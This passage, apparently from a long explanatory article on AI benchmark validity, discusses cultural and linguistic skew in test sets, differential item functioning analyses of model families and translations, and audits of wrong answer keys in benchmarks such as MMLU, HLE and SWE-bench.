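H = −(1/log k) Σ p_j log p_j

The p_j are scaled to add up to 1, and H runs from 0 to 1. Uzunoğlu and colleagues computed H for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models. They then pruned questions that were too similar to others, removing more from the benchmarks with low Harmony. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, stayed fairly stable. Scores on PubMedQA, which covers medical research, changed substantially, often by more than chance would explain.

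For the two regions above, Harmony is about 0.27 for Model X and 0.61 for Model Y. The low figure for X is a useful warning. But Y would score 80% under any mix of the two regions, so its total isn't misleading, and its Harmony is still well below 1 because the regions differ in size. Low Harmony is therefore a reason to look at the group scores, but it doesn't prove that the total is misleading. High Harmony also doesn't show that a test matches its makers' claim. Uzunoğlu and colleagues find subdomains by clustering questions on which a model makes similar predictions, and these clusters need not correspond to countries or groups of people.

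### What popular tests contain

BoolQ's scores are stable under pruning, but more than half of the locations in it are in one country. This figure comes from *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025), which is also the source of *The Benchmark Trap*'s remarks on Western and male-centred questions. Kraft and colleagues chose 30 benchmarks that researchers often cite or developers often use to report results. For 20 of them, they looked up the people, places and events from the questions and answers in Wikidata, a public database, and recorded gender, occupation, religion and location.

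In BoolQ, 56% of the named locations were the United States, 9% the United Kingdom and 2% Canada. In StrategyQA, which tests reasoning about everyday and encyclopedic facts, the US accounted for 31% and the UK for 15%, followed by Brazil and Japan at 4% each. Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 datasets with enough data to tell. The benchmarks based on Wikipedia all mentioned far more men than women. In CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, 179 questions contained "he", "man" or "his", and 49 contained the female equivalents. Two other tests of everyday knowledge, WinoGrande and HellaSwag, came closest to gender balance.

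These figures show a skew, but whether it is unfair depends on the claim made for the dataset. BoolQ's questions come from Google searches, so it may have about the right share of American questions for a sample of what people ask Google in English, but it has far too many for a test of knowledge about the world. The counts for CommonsenseQA are harder to defend, because its makers could have written "she" in many of those questions without changing what the questions test. Kraft and colleagues did not run any models, so their study can't show how much these skews affect scores or rankings.

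Poor documentation makes such judgements harder. Twenty-nine of the 30 benchmarks are entirely in English, but only 12 of the papers mention the language. None of the makers said they built their benchmark to represent social groups better, and only three papers clearly flag social biases in their data. One of the three introduces GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its makers state that they don't claim it represents the questions that come up in scientific practice. They therefore can't be accused of overclaiming on this point, but users still have to decide what a GPQA score means.

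Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, went further and checked whether rankings change. They studied MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Developers often machine-translate it from English to test models in other languages. Singh and colleagues drew 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all, and had at least three people judge whether each one required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect.

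Global MMLU reports that 28% of a sample of MMLU questions required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. The share ranged from 68% in the humanities to about 3% in science and mathematics. North America accounted for 64.5% of the region labels and Europe for 20.4%, a total of 84.9%. Of the culture labels, 86.5% were for Western culture and 1.1% for African. Some questions also have instructions that tie them to a country, such as those in the moral scenarios section, which ask for judgements by US moral standards.

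The 28% estimates the share in a version of MMLU where all subjects count equally, because the sample has 50 questions from every subject. The real MMLU has many more questions in some subjects than in others, so its share could be higher or lower.

Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models on the whole sample, on its culture-specific questions, and on the remaining questions. Compared with the whole-sample ranking, an average of 5.7 models changed rank on the culture-specific questions, moving 7.3 places in total. On the remaining questions, an average of 3.4 models changed rank, moving 3.7 places in total. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that culture-specific questions distort rankings.

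The two parts differ in size and subject, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The remaining questions make up 72% of the whole sample, so a ranking based on them was likely to resemble the overall one. There are only 792 culture-specific questions, so chance has more effect on their ranking. Of these, 56% are from the humanities and 3% from science and mathematics, compared with 10% and 45% of the remaining questions. A model that is good at history and poor at physics would therefore rank higher on the culture-specific part even without special knowledge of Western culture. Singh and colleagues use this difference in subjects to explain why models did better on the culture-specific part. When they tested some of the models on a smaller set with 200 questions of each kind, the models did worse on the culture-specific ones. Reweighting both parts to the same mix of subjects would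 give a fairer comparison.

### Groups with no questions, and translated tests

Reweighting cannot help a group that has no questions. In the variance formula, n_j would be zero, so any weight above zero would make the standard error infinite. Having only a few questions is little better. If region B had five, and a model answered about half of such questions correctly, giving them half of the total weight would mean that region alone gave the total score a standard error of about 11 points. The makers then have to write more questions or drop the group from their claim.

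Developers usually add missing languages by translating existing questions. Every language then has the same questions, so developers can compare a model's Greek with its Swedish. But a question about US law is still about US law when translated into Estonian, so a translated test can look balanced by language and still lean heavily towards one country's subject matter. Reweighting the questions can't fix this if none of them are about Estonian law.

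Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), in *MultiLoKo*, measured how much it matters whether questions are written locally or translated from English. For each of 31 languages, they took passages from heavily visited Wikipedia pages and discarded topics that annotators judged to be globally known. Native speakers then wrote 500 questions per language about the remaining topics. Human translators also translated the English questions into the other 30 languages. The researchers tested 11 models on half of the material, which gave each language other than English 250 local questions and 250 translated ones.

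For some languages, the two sets gave very different scores, with gaps of up to 22 points for GPT-4o, 21 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 17 for Llama 3.1 405B. The standard error of such a difference is only about 4 points for a model that answers a third of the questions correctly, so these gaps are too large to be chance. Models scored higher on the translated questions than on the local ones in some languages and lower in others. A developer deciding which languages to improve would have set different priorities depending on which set they used.

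Yet the ranking of the models by average score stayed the same. The errors largely cancelled when Hupkes and Bogoychev averaged over languages, as errors did in the rebuilt image benchmarks. This is reassuring for someone who wants the best model across 31 languages, but less so for someone who needs a model for Khmer, because rankings within a single language can differ even when the averages are stable.

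The local questions vary in difficulty as well as subject matter, so subject matter does not explain all of a gap in scores. For example, models scored higher in Tagalog than in almost any other language, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog writers wrote easier questions.

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) provide the newest evidence on model rankings within single languages. In *Gold vs. Translation*, they compared machine-translated MMLU with tests that people wrote in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. They ran 29 models on seven pairs of tests and used Kendall's τ to measure how well the two rankings in each pair agreed. Kendall's τ is roughly the share of model pairs that the two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

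They also checked whether the agreement arose only because strong models do well on everything. They predicted each model's score on the native test from its size and its reading comprehension in the language, then added its translated MMLU score to see whether the prediction improved. They called an improvement robust if, among other conditions, it survived leaving out any one family of models.

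| Native test | Kendall's τ | Does translated MMLU improve the prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams (Skolprov) | 0.89 | Robustly |
| Estonian school exams (Exam-ET) | 0.88 | Robustly |
| Lithuanian exams (INCLUDE) | 0.87 | Robustly |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quizzes (NRK-Quiz) | 0.85 | Robustly |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | Marginally |
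| Estonian exams (INCLUDE) | 0.72 | Marginally |
| Facts about Sweden (SwedishFacts) | 0.51 | No significant improvement |

A τ of 0.89 means the two tests disagree on the order of roughly one pair of models in 18. At 0.51, they disagree on roughly one pair in four. For Skolprov, the translated score explained a further 12.8% of the variation in native scores. A Swedish university could probably use translated MMLU to choose a model for exam-style work, but a Swedish newspaper that needs facts about local politicians should not rely on it.

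The share of culture-specific questions does not fully explain the pattern. NRK-Quiz has many questions about Norway, yet translated MMLU still predicts its results well. Within the translated MMLU tests, rankings on culture-specific and other questions were also very similar (τ of 0.91 to 0.94), which is further reason for caution about the rank changes in *Global MMLU*. Part of this agreement may come from the wide range of model sizes, from under 2 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, since the largest models will outscore the smallest on almost any test.

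SwedishFacts is also the only native test without multiple-choice answers, so its low agreement could come partly from the format. Thellmann and colleagues acknowledge this. They also used only one translation service and five languages from one part of Europe. Their results are better evidence that translated tests vary in usefulness than that local subject matter causes the variation. Translation can also introduce errors into individual questions, which is a separate problem from the mix of questions.

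Writing local tests removes the foreign subject matter but introduces another bias. *Multilingual European Language Models* (Barth and Rehm, 2025), which reviews seven benchmarks that cover several European languages, notes that tests built from local exams favour the local culture, as their makers intend. Such tests also make languages harder to compare, because a Greek exam and a Swedish one differ in content and difficulty. Makers can use the same questions in every language or locally relevant ones, and if they include both, they still need a rule for combining the scores. This part of the problem is unavoidable, but presenting translated American exams as a test of what people in each country know is an avoidable mistake.

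### When the questions misrepresent their own group

Reweighting works only if the questions in each group are a fair sample of that group, however many there are. Suppose all 150 questions on region B came from one quiz about capital cities. Model X's 50% would then be its accuracy on capitals, and it still wouldn't measure what X knows about the region if it were given half the weight in the total score.

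In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025) show by experiment what happens when this condition fails. They began with student records in which men and women had similar results, and assumed that these records accurately described a fair world. They then distorted copies of the records in known ways, trained small classifiers on them to predict whether a student would pass a course, and scored each classifier on both the original and the distorted test data.

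They introduced two kinds of distortion. For label bias, they lowered the marks of one sex before deciding who had passed, so that some students who deserved a pass were recorded as failing. For selection bias, they removed students in one of three ways:

- Random selection removes members of the disadvantaged group at random.
- Self-selection removes members of that group too, but more often those with low marks.
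- Malicious selection removes students who passed from the disadvantaged group and students who failed from the other group.

Legast and colleagues used one measure of accuracy and four of fairness. Label bias distorted the three that compare predictions with the recorded results, but had no effect on the other two, one of which is the difference between the groups' predicted pass rates. Label bias caused the largest errors, but selection bias distorted all five measures. After self-selection, for example, comparing predicted pass rates made models look fairer than they were, because many of the disadvantaged group's weaker students were missing from the test.

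These errors also changed which methods looked best, so a developer with only the distorted test data would have picked the wrong one. Legast and colleagues tried eight techniques for making models fairer. Under malicious selection, four of them improved both fairness and accuracy on the original test data, but on the distorted data they seemed to reduce accuracy without improving fairness. Two others appeared to close the gap between the groups on the distorted data, but had introduced a bias against the advantaged group.

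This evidence comes from small models and tables of student data, and the size of the effects may not carry over to language models. The experiment also relies on an undistorted copy for comparison, which makers of real tests lack. But the reason for the errors is general. Random selection leaves the make-up of each group unchanged, so a group's average accuracy stays about right and reweighting can restore the total. Self-selection and malicious selection change who is left within each group, which reweighting the groups cannot correct.

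Makers can check for this problem by repeating the six steps inside each group, for instance by comparing the topics of the region B questions with a list of what the claim covers. They will soon have too few questions to divide further. If they divide 150 questions evenly among ten topics, each topic has 15, and a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of 13 points per topic. Readers need to know where the makers stopped dividing, because the makers haven't checked the balance of the questions below that level.

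## Checking whether single questions favour some models

A test can have the right number of questions on every topic and still include questions that some test-takers find easier for reasons unrelated to their overall ability. People who make school and licensing exams find these by checking for differential item functioning, or DIF ("item" is the testing term for a question). DIF occurs when people from different groups have about the same knowledge and skill, but one group does substantially better on a question. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) describes how the American Educational Testing Service (ETS) checks for it. In AI evaluation, the groups can be families of models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, or the different language versions of one test.

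### Matching on ability first

A gap in average scores can't show differential item functioning (DIF), because the groups may differ in ability. Suppose weak test-takers have a 30% chance of answering a question correctly and strong ones have an 80% chance, whichever group they belong to. If four-fifths of group one are strong and four-fifths of group two are weak, 70% of group one and 40% of group two will get the question right. The 30-point gap comes entirely from the difference in ability, and the question has no DIF.

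Testers therefore compare people of similar ability, which they usually judge by total score. Zieky acknowledges a worry that this is circular, since a biased test is a poor measure of ability. To reduce the problem, ETS runs the check twice. After the first run, its analysts remove questions with high DIF from the total, then match people on the remaining questions and recalculate. ETS also gathers other evidence that the scores are valid.

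Neither remedy can detect a bias that all the questions share. If every question favoured group one to the same degree, group one's totals would also rise, so analysts would match its members with more able members of group two, and no question would stand out. DIF compares questions with each other, so makers still have to compare the whole test with its claim. For the same reason, DIF can't show whether a test of a model's political views leans one way as a whole.

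### A worked example

The most common way to calculate DIF is the Mantel-Haenszel method, which its inventors published in 1959 for studies of disease. Suppose 400 people answer a question, and testers sort them into two ability bands by total score:

| Ability band | Group one, right | Group one, wrong | Group two, right | Group two, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| High | 90 | 10 | 80 | 20 |

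In the low band, the odds of a right answer are 40 to 60 in group one and 20 to 80 in group two, so group one's odds are 2.67 times as high. In the high band, they are 2.25 times as high. The method combines the bands into one figure, the common odds ratio. Let a and b be the numbers of right and wrong answers in group one, c and d the same for group two, and n the total in the band. Then

α = Σ(ad/n) / Σ(bc/n)

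= (40 × 80/200 + 90 × 20/200) / (60 × 20/200 + 10 × 80/200)

= (16 + 9) / (6 + 4) = 2.5

If someone in group two has an even chance on this question, an equally able person in group one has a 71% chance.

ETS converts the ratio to its own scale of difficulty, called the delta scale:

MH D-DIF = −2.35 ln(α) = −2.35 × 0.916 = −2.15

The minus sign means the question is harder for group two. ETS sorts questions into three categories. Category A (negligible) covers values below 1 in size or not significantly different from zero. Category C (large) covers values at least 1.5 in size and significantly greater than 1. Category B covers everything else. A value of 1.5 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.9, which would turn a 50% chance into a 65% chance.

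The example's value of 2.15 is well past the threshold for size, but the evidence is only just strong enough. With 400 people, the standard error is about 0.6, so the value is 1.9 standard errors above 1. That passes a one-sided test at the 5% level but falls just short of the two or so standard errors required by the rule of thumb in *Mantel-Haenszel DIF and PROX are Equivalent!*. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, say that the analysis needs at least hundreds of people in each group, if not thousands.

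Raw averages could have hidden the problem. If 80% of group one and 50% of group two were in the low band, exactly half of each group would get the question right.

### Why a flagged question may be fair

A question with a large DIF value can still be fair, depending on whether the cause of the difference is part of what the question is supposed to measure. Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, calls DIF a necessary but not sufficient condition for bias in a question. Zieky gives the example of a question about breast cancer that women find easier than equally able men do. It is fair in a licensing exam for nurses if all nurses ought to know the answer, but it might be unfair in a test of general knowledge, even though the statistic is the same in both cases.

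ETS leaves this decision to people. Its test assemblers prefer category A questions, and they may use one from category C only if the test plan requires it and the cause doesn't seem to be bias. They must also document the reason and get a second reviewer to agree. When ETS can calculate DIF only after people have taken the test, reviewers who did not work on it examine every category C question, and ETS stops scoring any they judge possibly unfair.

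Maeda and Lu looked for the causes of DIF in 42,180 English and mathematics questions that US public-school students answered between 2013 and 2023. When they compared boys and girls, about 6% of the questions had a DIF value of at least 1 in either direction, and about 1.2% reached 1.5. They trained a language model to predict DIF from a question's wording for eight pairs of groups, then traced its predictions to single words. "Narrator" and "summarize" led the model to predict that a question favoured girls, while "growth", "decay" and "rounded" led it to predict that a question favoured boys. Many of the words marked subtopics the test plan included on purpose.

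Small subtopics attract DIF because of how matching works. Suppose a test has 80 arithmetic questions and 20 writing questions, and two groups have the same total score but different strengths:

| | Arithmetic | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group one | 62 of 80 (77.5%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 70 |
| Group two | 58 of 80 (72.5%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 70 |

Because the two groups have equal totals, group one's lead of four answers in arithmetic must be balanced by a deficit of four in writing. But the four answers are spread over 80 questions in arithmetic and only 20 in writing, so the gap per question is 5 percentage points in arithmetic and 20 in writing. On the delta scale, a typical arithmetic question would have a value of about 0.6, which is negligible, and a typical writing question about 1.9, which is large. Maeda and Lu suggest the same explanation for their results. Girls may write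 better than boys with the same total score, and boys may do better on the other questions, but only the writing questions are flagged because there are fewer of them.

Their evidence is only suggestive. The language model explained between 4% and 32% of the variation in DIF, depending on the groups, and a word that predicts DIF may not cause it. Some of the words are also hard to defend as subtopics. For example, the names "John", "Karen" and "Aaron" predicted questions that favoured White students, although this could be noise, since words like "a" and "two" were also on the lists. The test writers had also followed fairness guidelines, so a less carefully written test may contain more real flaws.

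The same arithmetic applies to World Facts, which has the same 80/20 split. Suppose two families of models have equal total scores, but one does better on questions about the West and the other does better on questions about the rest of the world. The 20 questions about the rest of the world would show much more DIF than the 80 about the West. If the makers of World Facts deleted every flagged question, they would remove questions about the region that already has too few. Since they claim that the two regions count equally, they should add questions about the rest of the world instead.

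Makers therefore need to find out why a flagged question is easier for one family and check the reason against what they claim to test. If the reason is better knowledge of Kenya, a question about Nairobi should be easier for that family. If the reason is that training made the family familiar with an unusual answer format, the makers should change the format, unless they also claim to test the ability to handle it. If the family's training data contained the question, that is a flaw under almost any claim.

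### Differences between model families

Researchers need each model's answer to each question to run these checks, but many published results give only totals. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* that a science of AI evaluation depends on having results for each question.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, used a public collection of these answers to look for DIF between five families of models: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral (including Mixtral) and Phi. They studied five benchmarks with between 1,267 and 14,042 questions each. For question i and model m, they estimated the chance of a right answer as

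Pr(right) = σ(η_im + b_i + δ_i,f(m)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here η_im is how well the model's abilities suit the question, b_i is how easy the question is, and δ_i,f(m) is the remaining advantage or disadvantage for the model's family f(m). The family effects for each question add up to zero. Zheng and Yang estimated η without using the family labels and allowed for between 8 and 128 separate abilities, depending on the benchmark. They then measured each question's DIF as the difference between its highest and lowest family effects.

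Next, they tested whether questions with high DIF affect rankings:

1. They split the people and organizations that had uploaded the models into two halves, so that the models used to choose the questions came from different uploaders than the models they would rank.
2. They sorted the questions by topic and difficulty, and kept the half with the least DIF in each category. They weighted these questions so that every category counted as much as before.
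3. They scored the other half of the models on this low-DIF subset and compared the ranking with the one from the full benchmark.
4. They repeated the comparison with 1,000 random subsets that had the same size and the same mix of topics and difficulty. Any short test will reorder some models by chance, and the random subsets show how many.

The overall rankings barely changed. Kendall's τ between the full and low-DIF rankings was between 0.90 and 0.95, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families swapped places. But Zheng and Yang were most interested in near-ties, meaning pairs from different families that were within one percentage point of each other on the full benchmark:

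| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed by the low-DIF subset | Reversed by a typical random subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On the first four benchmarks, the low-DIF subset reversed more near-ties than any of the 1,000 random subsets did. About half of the near-ties would reverse if the full benchmark gave no information about which model would lead on the low-DIF subset, and MMLU-Pro's reversal rate is close to that. On WinoGrande, the low-DIF subset reversed no more near-ties than random subsets did. WinoGrande has the fewest questions, which is probably why even random subsets reversed a third of its near-ties.

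Some pairs of models with larger score gaps also switched order. Among all pairs within five points of each other on MMLU-Pro, the low-DIF subset reversed the order of 23.6%, compared with 4.5% for a typical random subset.

The benchmarks did not consistently favour any model family. When Zheng and Yang scored the same Gemma models on the low-DIF subsets, the models' average rose by 2.0 points on MMLU and fell by 0.5 on HellaSwag. These results are therefore not evidence that benchmarks in general are biased towards one developer's models.

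Differences between families explain only part of the reversals. Near-tied models from the same family also swapped places about 10 percentage points more often than under random subsets on each of the four benchmarks, so choosing questions by DIF must change the test in other ways as well. For near-tied models from different families, the excess was 6.7 to 18.0 points larger. The size of the total effect also depends on how one adjusts for ability. With a different method, the excess on MMLU fell from 24.4 points to 9.2, although the excess remained significant on all four benchmarks.

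The low-DIF ranking isn't a corrected version of the full ranking. Zheng and Yang say that their results don't justify removing questions, and they couldn't find what the high-DIF questions had in common. They had two OpenAI models label 250 of these questions and 250 similar ones for ten features, such as wordplay, negation and the need for factual knowledge. None of the features reliably distinguished the two sets. Yet the family effects aren't just noise, because they partly recurred when Zheng and Yang estimated them separately from each half of the uploaders. Without a known cause, nobody can check these questions against a claim. A buyer should therefore treat models from different families as tied if they are less than a point apart, unless there is evidence that their order stays the same when the questions change.

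### Differences between languages

The groups in a DIF analysis can also be translations of the same test. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, ran about 100 models on two translated benchmarks, MGSM (250 grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages) and a part of Global MMLU (400 questions in 7 languages). They used item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' abilities and questions' difficulties together. The simplest version is

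Pr(right) = σ(θ_i − b_j)

where θ_i is the ability of model i and b_j the difficulty of question j. They estimated the difficulties separately in each language and looked for questions whose difficulty had shifted relative to English.

Matching on ability is a problem across languages. Suppose a model solves 70% of the problems in English and 40% in Swahili. If ability means skill at arithmetic, the model has the same ability in both languages, and every problem that is harder in Swahili has DIF. If it means skill at arithmetic in a particular language, the model has two abilities, and we can't tell from the scores which level in Swahili equals which level in English. Dhar and colleagues call matching across languages ill-defined for this reason.

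They got around this by using as fixed points the quarter of the questions whose difficulty rankings varied least between languages. They assumed that these questions were equally hard in each language after allowing for overall differences, and measured the others against them. On average, 48.3% of the remaining MGSM problems and 31.8% of the remaining Global MMLU questions differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. Swahili had the highest shares, 63% on MGSM and 69% on Global MMLU, and Telugu was also at 63% on MGSM. The average shifts were 1.14 and 1.50 logits (the units of θ and b), compared with ETS's threshold for large DIF of about 0.64 logits.

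These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. They leave out the most stable quarter of the questions, and if none of those had shifted, the shares would be about 36% and 24% of the whole benchmarks. The average shifts ignore direction, so random errors in the estimates make them larger instead of cancelling out. But if a translator made every question harder by the same amount, the method would treat this as an overall difference between the languages and wouldn't flag any questions. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may cope better with Swahili.

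Still, the results show that an overall comparison between languages can hide many changes in single questions. Dhar and colleagues suggest checking these questions one by one, then retranslating or removing them. That decision should also depend on what the test is meant to show. A clumsy translation is a flaw if the test is supposed to measure mathematics. But if a problem is hard because it uses an ordinary Swahili word that is rare in models' training data, it may be a good question for a test of how well models serve Swahili speakers.

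### Models as test-takers

DIF methods assume that test-takers are a sample from some population. For school exams, this could be all the pupils in a year group, but the equivalent for AI models is unclear. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of which come from a few pretrained ones. If 100 models in a Mantel-Haenszel table are versions of the same original, and that original happened to learn the answer to a question, the method may count one accident as 100 separate pieces of evidence. Zheng and Yang limited this by keeping at most five models per uploader in each family. Their main pattern also held when they left out models whose names suggested merging or adaptation, and when they left out any one family. But their five families don't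 include closed models such as GPT and Claude, so the results may not apply to those.

Using fewer models creates a different problem, because results for single questions can become unreliable. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated benchmark results under 18,000 conditions to test how well four estimation methods recovered the true values. The older methods could become too slow for large benchmarks, and the faster ones could give unreliable rankings and results for single questions when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a normal distribution. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), which applies item response theory to coding agents, cites this work for the finding that 30 models are too few to estimate the properties of questions well. Researchers can check their own case by simulating answers from their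 fitted statistical model and seeing whether their method recovers the values used in the simulation.

Even good estimates apply only to the models whose answers were used to compute them. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) makes this point about item response theory in general. A question that separates today's models may be easy for all of next year's, and its DIF would then disappear even though the question hadn't changed.

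Ability may also have more dimensions than the analysis allows for, in which case fair questions can show DIF, as the writing questions did in the example above. Zheng and Yang allowed for many abilities, but in half of their analyses the largest number they tried gave the best predictions, so they may have missed some. They also tried to replace each low-DIF question with one that required the same abilities. When they insisted on a close match, they found only one pair in all of MMLU. An apparent quirk of a model family may therefore be a real skill that the analysis left out.

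Sühr and colleagues raise a deeper objection, which concerns measurement invariance. A test has this property if people of equal ability have the same distribution of answers whatever group they belong to. In symbols,

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where X is the set of answers, ξ the ability, y any level of it, g the group, and F the distribution. A question with DIF violates this condition. If a test lacks measurement invariance, equal scores can mean different things in different groups.

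Sühr and colleagues argue that nobody can take this property for granted when models have learned from different data. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Suppose a developer trains a model further on legal texts, which raises its accuracy by 10 points in law and lowers it by 20 in chemistry. The model gains about 176 correct answers and loses about 61, so its MMLU score rises by 0.8 points. Sühr and colleagues find it absurd to say that this training has raised the model's general intelligence. They accept that MMLU can still be useful for ranking models, but add that rankings tend to stay stable from one test to another only when the models learned from the same data. The results from the image benchmarks, where errors in scores largely cancelled out, are therefore less reassuring.

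The objection is strong against claims to measure "general intelligence", but it doesn't show that comparisons between differently trained models are always invalid. Invariance is partly testable, and the family-DIF results suggest that violations matter mainly when scores are close. A narrower claim would also avoid much of the difficulty. If the claim is only that MMLU measures the share of its exam questions that a model answers correctly, the 0.8 points the model gained from extra legal training are a fair part of its score.

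## Checking the answer key: errors and contested judgements

A good answer can lose marks because the answer key is mistaken, as it would be if World Facts gave Sydney as the capital of Australia. It can also lose marks because the key records one side of a real disagreement, such as whether a joke is offensive. The makers can correct the capital, but changing the label on the joke would only replace some people's judgement with other people's, so some bias is unavoidable.

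Dataset makers can distinguish errors in the answer key from contested judgements by asking whether informed reviewers would agree after seeing the evidence. Geographers with an atlas will agree that Canberra is Australia's capital, but people may still disagree about a joke even when they know its context and each other's arguments. Reviewers should answer before they see the key or anyone else's answer, or they may agree out of deference. They should also have varied backgrounds, because similar people can agree on a question that divides everyone else.

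Reviewers sometimes agree that a question has no single answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a question that asks for the energy of a physical system without saying which of two conventions to use, although they give energies that differ by a factor of four. An expert fixed this avoidable flaw by specifying the convention.

Reviewers may also be unable to reach a verdict. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge in many fields. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Experts could not resolve their disagreements about some of the 689, but others needed specialists or references that the team lacked, which doesn't make them contested. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test of reading long documents,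 sensibly lists about 95 questions where a capable system's answer differed from the key but nobody could prove the key wrong, and leaves those keys unchanged.

### How often keys are wrong

In the newest audit, Liang Yue and Eric Vance put 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models and found wrong answer keys for 63 of the 69 disputed questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). That is 1.2% of the questions tested, but the true share could be higher because the audit would miss any wrong key that the models agreed with.

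Checking a whole test, or a random sample of it, gives a better estimate. *SALUS* (2026) reports a manual review of 200 random tasks from BIRD, a test of turning plain questions into database queries. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), seven annotators spent about two years reviewing the labels of scanned documents. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) compares original ImageNet labels with corrected ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports an audit of very hard mathematics problems, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. Ansari and colleagues had physicists check every question in CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory.

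| Test set | Questions checked | Share with faults |
|---|---|---|
| CMT-Benchmark | All 50 | 60% |
| FrontierMath | All 350 | 42% |
| BIRD | 200 of 1,534, at random | 34% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | All 731 by an automatic filter, then 286 in depth | About 30% |
| RVL-CDIP | The test pages | 11.8%, including "unsure" |
| ImageNet | 30,908 records | 8.1% |

The auditors counted different things as faults, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. The physicists, for example, included missing assumptions as well as wrong answers. Still, the hardest tests have some of the highest rates, perhaps because few people can check them. Test makers can also badly underestimate the problem. When Epoch AI wrote *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, before the audit, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be cautious.

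One round of corrections may not remove all of a test's errors. BIRD's makers updated their test in November 2025, but 47 of the 68 faulty tasks in the random sample were still faulty afterwards. SWE-bench Verified, an older programming test, was a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench. In 2024, engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks that one of the company's models often failed, so at least 16% of the whole set was faulty. Many of the faulty tasks had tests that rejected working code, for instance because it lacked a function name that the instructions never mentioned. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation five months later after its second audit.

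Researchers have known about such errors for years. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2021 paper in which Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller called label errors in test sets "pervasive", and a July 2025 audit in which FutureHouse judged about 30% of HLE's chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that some mathematics answer keys treated percentage growth as if it added the same amount each year, which any group of mathematicians would agree is a mistake.

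### Why failed questions are a misleading sample

Many auditors look only at questions that models fail, since wrong keys are concentrated there. The share of wrong keys among those questions is a poor guide to the share in the whole test, because it also depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose 50 keys in a test of 1,000 questions are wrong, and a model never matches a wrong key. If it answers 90% of the other 950 questions correctly, it fails 95 of them, and wrong keys account for 50 of its 145 failures, or 34%. If it answers 98% correctly, it fails only 19, and wrong keys account for 72% of its failures.

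In their physics audit, Ansari and colleagues examined 308 apparent errors by the model GPT-5.6-Sol on six tests. They attributed 194 to faulty questions or keys, 95 to scoring that rejected correct answers, and only 19 to the model. But on four of the tests, they examined only questions that the model had failed on every attempt. Of HLE's 202 physics questions, the model failed 98, and they found 86 of these to be faulty. Those 86 make up 43% of the full set.

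Test makers create the same problem when they build a test from questions that models fail. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 47% of the labels are wrong in one part of ImageNet-Hard, an image test built this way. On images whose true labels were known, the paper's human annotator missed 29% of the wrong labels and never rejected a right one. This annotator's count of wrong labels would therefore be too low, and dividing it by 0.71 corrects for the misses.

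Reviewing the questions that models get wrong is still an easy way to find errors in the answer key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, describes a hand review of every multiple-choice question that at most one model answered correctly. The review found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam. Fully automatic checks can do much worse. One common method trains a model on the existing labels and flags the labels that the model confidently contradicts. On RVL-CDIP, this method caught only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels, because many errors followed a consistent pattern that the model had learned.

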